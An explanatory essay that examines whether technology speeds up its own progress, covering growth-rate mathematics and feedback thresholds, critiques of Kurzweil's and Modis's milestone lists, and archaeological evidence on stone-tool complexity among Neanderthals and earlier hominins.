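# Does technology speed up its own progress? The evidence from Neanderthals to "Internet time"

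## What would it mean for technology to speed itself up?

Accelerating technological change is the idea that technology speeds up its own progress. On this view, better tools and minds help people invent, and the inventions improve those tools and minds further, so each gain arrives sooner than the last. Archaeologists, economists and business writers have proposed versions of the idea for periods ranging from the whole of human evolution to a few years in the software industry.

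The story usually starts with Stone Age toolmakers. A better cutting edge brings in more food, a better-fed lineage can support a larger brain, and toolmakers with larger brains make better edges. Farming then feeds more people, who have more ideas. Writing preserves those ideas after their inventors die, and printing copies them cheaply. Industry builds machines that make other machines, and the wealth it creates pays for laboratories. Computers take over some of the work of designing the next computers. By the late 1990s some managers thought that Internet firms operated on "Internet time", with competition and product development running several times faster than elsewhere. People had long depended on what anthropologists call cumulative culture, the know-how that generations build up until no individual could invent it alone.

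Writers describe the feedback loop differently. Stout and Hecht (2017) find that two rival theories of human culture both imply that even a small first gain in the capacity for culture should set off feedback that leads to further brain evolution. They add that neither theory readily explains why this happened only in humans. In Time's *The Web We Weave*, the loop works through population. Better ways of getting food made survival more secure, so the population grew faster, and with more people, advances came more quickly. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* adds output to the loop. More ideas bring more output, which brings more people, who bring more ideas.

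The population version needs a Malthusian economy, where better technology raises the number of people and leaves average income roughly unchanged. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes most of human history this way. The population version also relies on ideas being nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use an idea at once without using it up. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) points out that a million office workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write the spreadsheet program only once. One extra inventor can therefore make everybody more productive. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) contrasts this with a virus, which can pass a useful mutation only to its own descendants, while people can also share ideas with their neighbours. Some ideas, such as the printing press and the Web, make all the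 others spread faster.

To say that technology speeds itself up is to claim that technology grows, that its growth rate rises, and that feedback causes the rise. Each claim needs separate evidence. Technology that improved by a steady 0.1 percent a year for ten thousand years would end up about 22,000 times better without speeding up. A growth rate can also rise for reasons other than feedback, such as a kinder climate or the arrival of a new crop from another continent. And it can rise once and then stay constant. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, accepts that economic growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but argues that a one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well as a long-running trend. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a paper on AI that improves AI, defines self-sustaining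 acceleration to exclude a one-off rise, requiring that progress keep raising the growth rate at a sustained pace.

### Growth rates, doublings and feedback

Acceleration means a rise in the growth rate, which is the increase in something's level, or amount, over a period divided by its level at the start. A rise from 100 to 102 in a year is growth of 2 percent, and so is a rise from 1,000 to 1,020. The second increase is ten times as large, but it isn't acceleration because the growth rate is the same.

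A quantity that grows at a steady 2 percent a year doubles about every 35 years. This is exponential growth: the growth rate stays constant, so every doubling takes the same time. The term can confuse here because in everyday speech "exponential" often just means "very fast". In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

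Let A stand for the level of technology. The simplest equation for technology that feeds on itself is

dA/dt = c·A^φ

The left side is how much technology improves per year, and c is a constant that sets the general pace. The exponent φ (phi) measures the returns to existing knowledge, or how strongly the stock of technology helps or hinders new invention. If φ is 0, the stock makes no difference and A grows by the same amount every year. If φ is negative, past discoveries make new ones harder, perhaps because earlier inventors have already found the easy things. If φ is positive, past discoveries make new ones easier. This is positive feedback, in which more of something leads to the production of still more of it.

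Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c·A^(φ−1). For any φ below 1, the exponent is negative, so the growth rate falls as technology improves. A positive φ is therefore not enough to make progress speed up, even though it means that each improvement makes the next one easier to produce.

For example, if A starts at 1 and c is 0.02, technology initially grows at 2 percent a year whatever the value of φ.

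| φ | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Growth rate when A reaches 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 years | 59 years | 83 years | 1% a year |
| 1 | 35 years | 35 years | 35 years | 2% a year |
| 1.5 | 29 years | 21 years | 15 years | 4% a year |

With φ = 0.5, the yearly improvement doubles from 0.02 to 0.04 by the time A reaches 4. Someone living through this would see more invention every year and could correctly say that knowledge helps produce more knowledge. But the level has quadrupled while the yearly improvement has only doubled, so the growth rate has halved. With φ = 1.5, the growth rate rises instead. A passes 100 in year 90 and 10,000 in year 99, and the formula reaches infinity at year 100.

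So the claim needs more than feedback. It needs feedback above a threshold, and in this equation the threshold is φ = 1.

### A second loop through people

Few economists would defend a φ that high. Jones assumes φ is below 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), another paper on AI research, calls a value above 1 fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then produce explosive growth on their own.

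Technology can still speed up its own progress when φ is below 1 if it increases the number of researchers. Jones's full equation is dA/dt = R^λ·A^φ, where R is the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add, and falls below 1 when they duplicate each other's work. If R stays fixed and φ is below 1, the growth rate must fall. But if R rises in proportion to A, because better technology feeds more people or because machines start doing research, yearly progress is proportional to A^(φ+λ). For example, if φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.75, neither exponent would produce acceleration alone, but their sum is 1.25, which is above the threshold of 1. Much of the debate over whether technology speeds itself up is therefore about whether it keeps adding researchers.

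Roodman uses simpler arithmetic to show what ideas contribute. Imagine an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double the labour, capital and skills, which doubles output. They also double technology, which doubles output again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so every input rises from 2 to 6, and output rises from 4 to 36. If technology had stood still, the same rule of reinvestment would have given 1, 2, 4 and so on, which is exponential growth. Reinvestment creates feedback in both cases, but the growth rate rises only when technology improves too.

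Historians can seldom measure φ and λ separately, so long-run studies tend to estimate the combined effect. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, uses an equation that amounts to

g = s·y^B

Here y is the level of whatever the study measures, g is its growth rate, s is a constant, and B is the growth exponent. Growth is exponential when B is 0, accelerates when B is above 0 and slows when B is below 0. If technology is the only variable, B is φ − 1, so the three rows of the table have B = −0.5, 0 and 0.5. If the number of researchers grows in proportion to technology, B is φ + λ − 1. Roodman's estimate of B for world output since 10,000 BCE is about 0.55. In Michael Kremer's 1993 model of population, the growth rate is proportional to the number of people, so B is 1.

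### Why the formula reaches infinity

Any B above 0 makes this formula reach infinity at a finite date. Each doubling of y multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. With B = 0.5 the fraction is about 71 percent, so the doublings take 29.3 years, then 20.7, then 14.6 and so on. Because the times shrink by a constant ratio, infinitely many doublings take a total of 100 years. With B = 0.1 each doubling is only 7 percent shorter than the last, and the total is 500 years.

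In Roodman's solution of the equation, the time left until infinity is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that each doubling of the world's size has multiplied its absolute growth by between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75, compared with 2 for exponential growth. That puts B between 0.5 and 0.75. At the lower value, an economy growing at 1 percent a year would reach infinity in about 200 years.

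The most famous use of such a formula is *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which extrapolated from two thousand years of population growth and arrived at an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. Population did not follow the curve. According to Roodman, its growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020.

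That failure counts against extending the curve, but much less against the claim that growth rates had been rising up to 1960, because growth can accelerate without heading for infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of something that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the pattern continued, growth would accelerate forever, but the level would still be finite on every date. The extended curve reaches infinity because, in its equation, the growth rate depends on a power of the level.

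The infinity also comes from assuming that feedback is instantaneous. Real inventions take time to spread before they can help anyone invent something else. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) show in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that any fixed delay in the loop, however short, removes the infinity in their models, though growth can still be faster than exponential. Ord reaches a similar result by treating progress as a series of separate trips around the loop. For the level to become infinite by a given date, the time per trip would have to shrink quickly towards zero. It can't shrink that far when each trip includes a growing season, as in farming, or a childhood, as in population growth.

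### What to measure

Nobody has a unit for technology as a whole. Researchers use stand-ins, and each has a weakness that matters later.

- Tool complexity, such as the number of parts in a tool or of steps in making it, is what archaeologists can study. Wood, hide and cord mostly rot, so the record is largely a record of stone.
- Population tracked new productive abilities fairly well for most of history, as Hanson argues. In the last century or so wealth has pulled ahead of it, partly because of the demographic transition, the shift from high to low birth and death rates as societies grow richer.
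- Output is the total value of goods and services. For the distant past, Hanson explains, the economist Brad De Long derived his output figures from population estimates, so they are hardly independent evidence.
- Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour, capital and other inputs. Economists traditionally calculate the technology term as a residual, whatever is left after they have counted everything else, and so it absorbs their counting errors. Fernald and Jones (2014) attribute part of the faster American growth after 1929 to changes in measurement.
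- Product cycles, the times between one version of a product and the next, suit the study of firms. A company can halve its cycle by putting half as much into each version.

The choice of scale can matter as much as the choice of stand-in. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose skill researchers usually measure in Elo points. Their Elo scores have risen roughly in a straight line, so the growth rate of those scores has fallen. But an Elo score is the logarithm of a more basic measure, based on the odds of winning, and the same programs have improved exponentially on that measure. Both scales are valid, so a claim that technology has accelerated is incomplete unless it specifies the units. Population and output at least have natural units.

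Li and colleagues calculate how many inventions an observer must see to tell a rising rate of invention from a constant one. If each invention improves technology by 10 percent and B is 0.5, their approximation gives about 24 inventions for a 5 percent chance of error. If each improves it by only 1 percent, the number is about 110. These figures are for an ideal observer who dates every invention exactly, knows the starting rate and knows how large an increase to look for. An archaeologist with a few hundred stone flakes and dating errors of several thousand years is in a much worse position.

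### The eras

The dates below are rounded, and specialists dispute many of them. The date for the first handaxes comes from The Observatory's *How Stone Tools, Fire, and Language Paved the Highway to Artificial Intelligence*.

| Era or development | Approximate date | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Oldowan tools | From 2.6 million years ago | Simple sharp flakes struck from stones |
| Acheulean tools | From 1.75 million years ago | Handaxes made to a planned shape |
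| Middle Palaeolithic | 300,000 to 40,000 years ago | Flakes from carefully prepared cores; in Europe, the work of Neanderthals |
| Upper Palaeolithic | From 45,000 years ago | Many more kinds of tool, and much more art and ornament |
| Farming | From 10,000 BCE | Domesticated plants and animals |
| Writing | From 3300 BCE | Records outside human memory |
| Printing in Europe | From 1450 | Cheap copies from movable type |
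| Industrial Revolution | 1760 to 1840 | Steam power and factories |
| Electronic computing | From the 1940s | Programmable machines for handling information |
| "Internet time" | Late 1990s | Rapid software releases over the Web |

Everything from farming onward fits into the last 0.5% of the time since the first Oldowan tools. That looks like acceleration, but anyone who draws up such a table today knows far more about recent inventions than ancient ones and has more reason to list them.

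## Do lists of great inventions show that change is speeding up?

Much of the popular case for accelerating change rests on tables like the one above. A writer dates the great turning points, sees that the gaps between them shrink towards the present, and infers that change is speeding up.

The American historian Henry Adams argued this way in "A Law of Acceleration", a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904. He estimated that world coal output had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900, which is exponential growth but not acceleration. In 1909, however, he divided history into phases and proposed that each lasts the square root of the one before, counted in years. If the mechanical phase took up the 300 years to 1900, the electrical phase would last about seventeen and a half years and the next one about four, which would bring human thought to its limit in 1921. The result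 depends on the unit, since counting in months gives an electrical phase of only five years. Adams explained the speed-up by analogy with gravity. He said that natural forces such as steam and electricity attract the mind, which falls towards them ever faster, like a comet towards the sun.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge attributed faster progress to greater intelligence. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, but humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. Vinge expected greater-than-human minds to make a similar jump, then build still greater minds even faster. He relied on the steady improvement of computer hardware, not on a list of inventions, and wrote that he would be surprised if such minds appeared before 2005 or after 2030. His history contains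 only one completed jump, from natural selection to human thought, which is weak evidence of a trend.

Robert Wright, whose essay in Time describes humanity as a "social brain", attributes the pace of innovation to the number of people and the contact between them. He puts the rate at one major innovation per 20,000 years in the Middle Palaeolithic and one per 200 years by about 10,000 BCE, a hundredfold rise. By his own figures, world population grew from 2 or 3 million to about 4 million over the same period, so it at most roughly doubled. If the pace of invention simply followed the number of people, as in Kremer's model, it should have risen by a similar factor. Closer contact might account for some of the difference, but so might the decay of older evidence. Wright's examples from the later date are combs and beer, and a wooden comb or a brew from 50,000 BCE would have left archaeologists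 very little to find.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil 2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil makes the most ambitious version of the argument, proposing a "law of accelerating returns" that covers biological evolution as well as technology. In his account, each stage creates a capability that is then used to produce the next stage. DNA led to brains, brains to technology, and technology to better technology. Kurzweil estimates that the rate at which people replace their basic technical approaches doubles every decade. By that estimate, the twentieth century amounted to about 20 years of progress at the pace of 2000, and the twenty-first would bring about 20,000 years of it. For computing he adds a second feedback loop, in which cheaper and better machines attract more investment in improving them. That investment can keep progress going even when each researcher achieves less, as happened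 in chip-making.

### How Kurzweil built his chart

Kurzweil's main evidence from history is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". Each milestone is a dot, placed horizontally by how many years ago it happened and vertically by how many years passed before the next milestone. Both scales are logarithmic, so the step from 10 to 100 years takes up as much room as the step from 100 million to a billion. The origin of life, near one end, came two billion years before the next milestone, and the personal computer, near the other, came fourteen years before the World Wide Web. The dots between them fall close to a straight line.

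The first version uses events Kurzweil chose. A second overlays fifteen lists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" and lists from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History. The dots form a thicker band because the lists include different events and date them differently, but the slope is much the same.

If change came at a steady pace and the list were complete, all the gaps would be equal and the dots would lie on a horizontal line, so the chart could in principle have provided evidence against acceleration. A sloping line is evidence for acceleration only if each milestone improved technology by roughly the same percentage. Kurzweil gives one dot each to the Cambrian explosion (the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago), to writing and the wheel, and to the personal computer, but nobody has a common scale for comparing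 them.

### Remembering the recent past in more detail

The most damaging objection is that people remember recent events in finer detail than distant ones. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber raises it against his own list in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. He finds that the subjects of major chapters in history books fit a pattern in which each interval is half as long as the last, from the spread of modern humans out of Africa some 40,000 years ago to a convergence around 2040. But he wonders whether the pattern only reflects how individuals and societies remember the past. They may give equal space in memory to longer and longer periods, so that the period between four and eight lifetimes ago gets about as much as the period between two and four.

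The way historians choose inventions could make steady progress look like it is speeding up. Suppose that people made exactly one important invention every year for the past million years, and that each improved technology by the same percentage, so the growth rate never changed. If a historian with limited space picked one invention from each tenfold step back in time, the listed inventions would tend to be closer together toward the present.

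| Invention on the list | Years until the next one on the list | Equally important inventions left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 years ago | 900,000 | 899,999 |
| 100,000 years ago | 90,000 | 89,999 |
| 10,000 years ago | 9,000 | 8,999 |
| 1,000 years ago | 900 | 899 |
| 100 years ago | 90 | 89 |
| 10 years ago | – | – |

The gap between each invention and the next is 90 percent of the earlier invention's age. When both scales are logarithmic, the five dots lie exactly on a straight line with the same kind of slope as Kurzweil's. The historian's list makes a million years of steady progress look as if it were speeding up.

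The dates can fall along the same straight line even if the historian doesn't choose them deliberately. Suppose the chance that an invention gets onto the list is 1 divided by its age in years, so that one from a century ago has a 1 percent chance and one from a thousand years ago has a 0.1 percent chance. Each tenfold stretch of time then supplies 2.3 entries on average, whether it covers 90 years or 900,000. A list reaching from ten years ago to a million would have about a dozen entries, scattered around the line.

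Real lists look very like this. Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, lists fourteen milestones in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis 2026), from the domestication of fire, 700,000 years before 2000, to AI, which he dates to 2023. For each of the first eleven, ending with the cluster of electricity, radio, cars and planes that he calls modern physics, the gap to the next milestone is between 44 and 75 percent of the milestone's age. Forgetting could produce this pattern, but so could events that really did come faster and faster.

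But the objection can't explain everything. Two of the last three gaps in Modis's table are 46 years. If milestones of equal rank had arrived every 46 years since the domestication of fire, there would have been about 15,000 of them, and historians would have forgotten nearly all. That the Stone Age contained thousands of lost events on the scale of the Industrial Revolution is very hard to believe. Either the recent entries are smaller events than the old ones, or change did speed up at some point, and probably both are true. Nobody can tell from such a list how large the speed-up was, when it happened, or whether it was continuous.

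### Modis's bell curve

Modis supplied much of the data behind Kurzweil's charts, and he thinks the acceleration is ending. For *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis 2002), he collected thirteen lists containing 302 dates in total, from the Big Bang to the present. He sorted the dates into time buckets that widen logarithmically into the past, choosing the widths so that each bucket contained one cluster of events. The clusters became 28 "canonical" milestones. This step is uncomfortably close to the worked example, because buckets that widen by a constant factor tend to produce milestones evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, whatever dates go into them.

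To measure complexity, Modis defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He assumes that all canonical milestones are about equally important, so the complexity each adds is a constant divided by the gap after it. If the gap is half as long, the milestone counts as adding twice as much complexity. The measure therefore depends only on the spacing of the dates.

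Modis thinks complexity leads to more complexity, but only up to a limit, because a system with too many connections stops adapting well. He therefore compared a curve in which the complexity added per milestone rises exponentially forever with one in which it rises and then falls in a bell shape. The bell shape is the growth rate of a logistic, or S-shaped, curve, which starts out exponentially and then levels off. The bell fitted somewhat better, with a confidence level of 70 percent against 30, and peaked around 1990. Modis also preferred it on common-sense grounds, because the exponential curve would have put every future milestone before about 2026.

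Two decades later, Modis's update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* compared the forecasts with events. The exponential curve had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018. Modis saw none, though someone else might have counted the smartphone. The bell curve put the next milestone at around 2033, but in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis 2025) he decided that AI was that milestone and had already arrived in 2023. He expects another around 2050, probably a cluster that includes bioengineering and quantum computing, and expects it to add less complexity than AI.

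The evidence for a decline is weak. Modis says that the milestones before the Renaissance follow a purely exponential trend and hardly affect the shape of the bell, so the evidence has to come from the later gaps. The 2026 table lists five: 287 years after the Renaissance, 103 after the Industrial Revolution, 46 after modern physics, 46 after the cluster of nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor, and 28 after the Internet. None is longer than the one before, so the downturn comes entirely from the curve that Modis chose to fit. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that his data could equally be the first half of a logistic curve or a sequence that ends in a singularity.

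### An end date that moves with the author

In *the singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), the blogger Kevin Drum extended Kurzweil's line to the present and complained that, by the extended line, the singularity seemed due immediately rather than in 40 years.

This follows because the chart's horizontal axis counts years before the present, and the gap between milestones is a roughly constant fraction of that number. As the number approaches zero, so does the gap, which implies infinitely many milestones just before the day the chart was drawn. Kevin Kelly points out in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that the same graph plotted in 1800 would have shown a singularity in 1800. Schmidhuber imagines a historian of 1525 who notes European printing around 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation about 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, history would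 converge around 1540.

The date of Modis's peak also moves. In 2002 he put it at about 1990, roughly ten years before he was writing. In the 2026 paper it falls between the Internet and AI, which works out at about 2015, again roughly ten years before the paper. When he applied his method in 2002 to Richard Coren's list of 13 evolutionary transitions, the peak came out around 1860. Modis called this exceptionally good agreement with his own date of 1990, though he conceded that it must be partly luck. The 130-year gap is small on a scale of billions of years, but it separates the age of steam from the age of the personal computer.

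Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, rejects Drum's extension as "utterly invalid". He argues that a straight line can justify a forecast only if the time axis is linear and the technology behind the trend has room to keep improving. He uses the charts of milestones only to show that change accelerated in the past, and bases his forecasts on other data, mainly the price and performance of computers.

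That is a fair answer to Drum, but it means the chart can't be read as a countdown, despite its title. It also does not solve the problem of memory, because the gaps in the worked example shrink from 900,000 years to 90 whichever axis one uses.

### Do the lists really agree independently?

Kurzweil anticipated the complaint that he had picked events to suit his theory. He answered that lists made by many observers for different purposes give the same result. That addresses the worry about his personal taste, but Schmidhuber notes that the historians Kurzweil relies on are all his contemporaries, so they look back from almost the same date. If people remember recent centuries in more detail, all fifteen lists will share that bias, and averaging them will remove only the differences between individual lists.

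The fifteen lists are also not fully independent of one another. Modis made two of them himself, and he says that the other twelve lists in his 2002 study influenced the one he made for it. The biochemist Paul Boyer supplied a list of events, but Modis assigned the dates. For his 2025 study, Modis added 25 milestones from ChatGPT after checking and editing them. These are hardly independent evidence, because ChatGPT was trained on what people had already written. Several eminent scientists also contributed, but they saw the existing list first and suggested only one or two additions each.

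Moreover, many of the lists have little to do with technology. The Britannica list begins with fossil bacteria, ends with modern humans and "Present", and includes no inventions. A timeline from the University of Arizona ends with "Early Humans" and then "Us". Modis wrote in 2002 that he included his own list partly because the other authors had neglected the twentieth century, except for Sagan, who had not covered it well. So in the part of the chart that matters most for claims about modern technology, where the gaps shrink to decades, the agreement is among a few lists rather than many observers, and Modis's own list is prominent among them.

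Sagan's list shows most clearly how a list's format sets the gaps between its entries. His calendar compresses 15 billion years into one year, so a day represents about 41 million years and a second about 475. His entries come roughly every 40 million years from the Cambrian to the early primates, and every 400 or 500 years from the first dynasties of Sumer and Egypt to the space age. Modis noticed that Sagan seemed to be filling in the calendar one slot at a time. Taken at face value, the list implies that civilization has changed at a constant pace for nearly 5,000 years, which is absurd. The smooth acceleration in other lists is also a product of their format.

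Even perfect lists would have the problem of mixing biology with technology. Kurzweil treats the invention of the computer as a continuation of the process that produced reptiles. But reptiles didn't result from earlier inventions, so a trend that includes both can't be evidence that technology speeds itself up. The older events don't speed up steadily either. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, finds that cosmic evolution slowed down for a few billion years after the Big Bang. Kurzweil sees smooth acceleration in his lists, but Modis uses much the same lists and divides the record into at least seven bursts with steadier stretches between them, one of which lasted almost 800 million years. He concludes that complexity also grew at a fairly constant, though high, rate during the twentieth century.

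To answer the objection, Kurzweil would need lists drawn up in different centuries, or a count that applies the same rule to every period. Stone tools are the closest thing to such a record for the time before writing.

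## How fast did technology change among Neanderthals and their ancestors?

Stone tools are the only technology with a record that runs from human ancestors 3.3 million years ago to recent times. Toolmakers in every period worked mainly by knocking flakes off a larger stone, so archaeologists can use the same measure for tools of any age. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the techniques used to make each kind of tool.

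### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Paige and Perreault list 33 toolmaking techniques, which they call procedural units, or steps. These include turning the stone between blows, heating it so that it flakes better, and pressing flakes off instead of striking them. They read published descriptions of ancient tools and recorded which of the 33 the makers had used, counting each technique once however often it was repeated. The sample covers 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology*. *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (Paige 2022) reports two steps at Lomekwi in Kenya, 3.3 million years ago, where the makers struck with a hammerstone and rested the stone on an anvil. It reports nine at Boxgrove in England, about 500,000 years ago.

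Paige and Perreault also counted the steps in tools that don't require cumulative culture, to compare against what an individual can manage alone. Chimpanzees in the Republic of Congo turn sticks into brush-tipped probes for fishing out termites, which takes six steps by Paige's count. Chimpanzees that crack nuts with a hammer and anvil use two. In one experiment, knappers struck flakes from stones at randomly chosen points, with no plan for the result, and still produced objects that looked like handaxes. The longest sequence had five steps. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* (Snyder, Reeves and Tennie, 2022) supplied another baseline from people with no experience of toolmaking. The baselines range from one step to six.

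Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* reports that the oldest tools took two to four steps to make. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the ranges for the two later periods.

| Period | Steps in a toolmaking sequence |
|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
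| Since 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |
| Baselines without cumulative culture | 1 to 6 |

The tools are significantly more complex than the baselines only after about 600,000 years ago. In 2022, using 56 sequences, Paige had estimated that tools passed the baseline much earlier, about 1.8 million years ago. Toolmakers at Nyabusosi in Uganda reached seven steps then, one more than the termite probe. So the date depends heavily on how far above the baseline a tool has to be to count.

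Whether the archaeological record shows acceleration depends on where one divides it. By Paige's counts, the longest known toolmaking sequence grew from two steps to seven between 3.3 and 1.8 million years ago, a factor of 3.5. It grew by another factor of 2.7 by about 10,000 years ago, when people in Finland made blades in 19 steps. The second period added twelve steps, compared with five in the first, but its percentage growth was slower. If the second period starts at 600,000 years ago instead, after more than a million years during which the longest sequence barely grew, its percentage growth was about twice as fast as in the first period. There is also no particular reason to treat the number of steps as the natural unit for measuring technology.

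The sample is also heavily skewed toward recent times, with 44 of the 56 sequences younger than 770,000 years. Even if toolmaking had never changed, the longest sequence would have a 79 percent chance of falling in that younger group. Paige tested for this. He first assumed that the rate at which new records appeared had changed once, and estimated that the change came between 740,000 and 40,000 years ago. When he allowed for errors in the dates and counts, the range stretched back to 2.7 million years ago. When he also thinned the recent sites until they were as sparse as the old ones, the range covered nearly the whole period studied.

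The typical tool is better evidence than the most complex one, because a larger sample doesn't by itself raise the median. The median was five steps before about 770,000 years ago and ten between then and the end of the last ice age, so a real increase seems likely. Over the past 12,000 years it has been only slightly higher, at 11.5. But people took up farming, writing and metalworking in that period, so stone tools were no longer a good guide to technology as a whole.

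Another bias is that archaeologists tend to describe the sophisticated tools at a site and neglect the plain ones, as Paige and Perreault note in *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years* (2023). Their data also lack entries from South America, most of Asia and West Africa.

The history looks different if complexity is measured by how deeply the steps depend on one another, as in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*. Striking a simple Oldowan flake involves four nested levels of action, while a late Acheulean flake involves six, because the maker first has to prepare the spot to strike. Paige cites a study of this kind in which the most complex technique is Levallois, a typical Neanderthal technique in which the maker shapes one face of the stone so that a later blow releases a flake of a planned form. Levallois ranks above the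 blades that came later, so by this measure complexity peaked in the Middle Palaeolithic.

### An ability older than the Neanderthals

The date of 600,000 years ago is close to when the ancestors of Neanderthals and of modern humans separated. If both lineages could build on the knowledge of earlier generations, the simplest explanation is that they inherited the ability from a common ancestor, though they could have evolved it separately.

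Paige directly compared how many steps Neanderthals and modern humans took to make tools, using only tools from before the end of the last ice age. Six toolmaking sequences by Neanderthals or the closely related *Homo heidelbergensis* had 9 to 13 steps, with a median of 10.5. Eleven by modern humans had 7 to 15, with a median of 10. The difference isn't statistically significant, but with 17 sequences, only a large difference would have been significant.

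Paige also counted the kinds of tools and cores in each of 122 collections. The median was 6.5 for Neanderthals and their relatives and 8 for modern humans. He calls this difference insignificant too, although he reports a p-value of 0.02, which most researchers would count as significant. So modern humans may have had somewhat more varied toolkits, but the ranges overlap so much that the figures give little support to the idea that only modern humans could accumulate techniques.

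Other evidence points to a similar date. According to ASU News, the period that began about 780,000 years ago also has the first consistent evidence of controlled fire and hearths, as well as wooden structures that people built with hafted tools (stone blades fixed to handles). *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the earliest cumulative culture between roughly 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, partly because hafting is very hard to learn just by watching. The maker has to prepare several parts separately, then join them, often with an adhesive.

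### Why did handaxes stay the same for so long?

If people could build on earlier inventions 600,000 years ago, it is puzzling that they seem to have added so little. Handaxes are the clearest example. Corbey, Jagich and colleagues (2016), in *The acheulean handaxe*, date the oldest to 1.76 million years ago and the youngest to 300,000 to 200,000 years ago, roughly a hundred thousand generations later. Makers across Africa, Europe and Asia gave them the same basic form. Later handaxes are generally smaller, thinner and more finely made, so the design did improve, but very little over that time.

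Middle Palaeolithic toolmakers had more ways of making flakes and blades. But *Modeling Effects of Local Extinctions on Culture Change and Diversity* (Premo and Kuhn, 2010) describes the same forms and methods recurring at different times and places, with truly new ones appearing very rarely.

Perhaps tools changed so little because early toolmakers could not think of anything new, or because they copied their elders so faithfully that new ideas never caught on. Premo and Kuhn find both explanations unsatisfactory. Nobody can observe such mental traits directly, and the people who settled northern Europe and Asia after 800,000 years ago must have solved many new problems. Strict conformity would also have had to last for thousands of generations across several continents.

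Paige suggests a gentler version, in which toolmaking reached a plateau because each extra step took more effort to learn than it was worth. Among chimpanzees that fish for termites, the young can repair a brush tip at two or three years old, but few ever master the whole procedure, and those that do master it between the ages of four and ten. A longer childhood, more dexterous hands or better teaching could make a further step worth learning. On this account, old techniques did lead to new ones, but the feedback was too weak to sustain itself without some other change.

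Corbey and colleagues think archaeologists have been too quick to assume that handaxe makers learned from one another. They propose that the form was at least partly under genetic control, as some complex behaviour in birds is. Their main argument rests on a study of a large sample of handaxes, which found less variation in size than copying errors should have produced. In experiments, people who copy an object by eye typically get its size wrong by 3 to 5 percent, and the errors compound as others copy the copies.

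If each copy of a handaxe were randomly 3 percent too large or too small, and nobody corrected the errors, then after 100,000 generations a typical handaxe would be more than 10,000 times too large or too small. Something clearly kept handaxes to size. It could have been genes, but it could also have been usefulness, since anyone who makes a handaxe too heavy to use will make the next one lighter. Corbey and colleagues reply that errors would have shown up however closely the form was tied to a function. That seems wrong for errors large enough to spoil the tool, but it may be true of small details of shape.

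Others argue that toolmakers kept reinventing the same techniques. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* holds that any individual of the species could work out how to make early tools alone, though they might learn from others where and when to make them. Tools would then stay the same because each generation had the same abilities and worked with the same kind of stone.

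Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, examined the dates of Oldowan sites in Africa and found no gap long enough to suggest that people had ever forgotten how to make stone tools. Both unbroken teaching and constant reinvention would leave such a record, so it is hard to tell them apart from dates alone.

Under either of these explanations, technology was not yet speeding up its own progress, though for different reasons. If genes fixed the form of the handaxe, it could improve only as fast as the genes changed. If everyone started from scratch, there was no growing stock of knowledge to make the next invention easier.

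### Losing techniques when groups died out

Premo and Kuhn propose that early people could invent perfectly well but kept losing what they had invented. They built a computer model of 100 groups on a grid, each with 25 people. Each person has one cultural trait, such as a way of preparing a stone, represented by a whole number. Everyone starts at 0. In each generation, the young copy the number of a randomly chosen adult in their group, but occasionally make a mistake that leaves their number one higher or one lower.

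Before each round of copying, every group faces a fixed chance of dying out. When one does, half of a neighbouring group moves into the empty place and brings its traits. After 100,000 generations, Premo and Kuhn took the most common number in each group and used the largest distance from 0 among them to measure how much change the whole population had accumulated.

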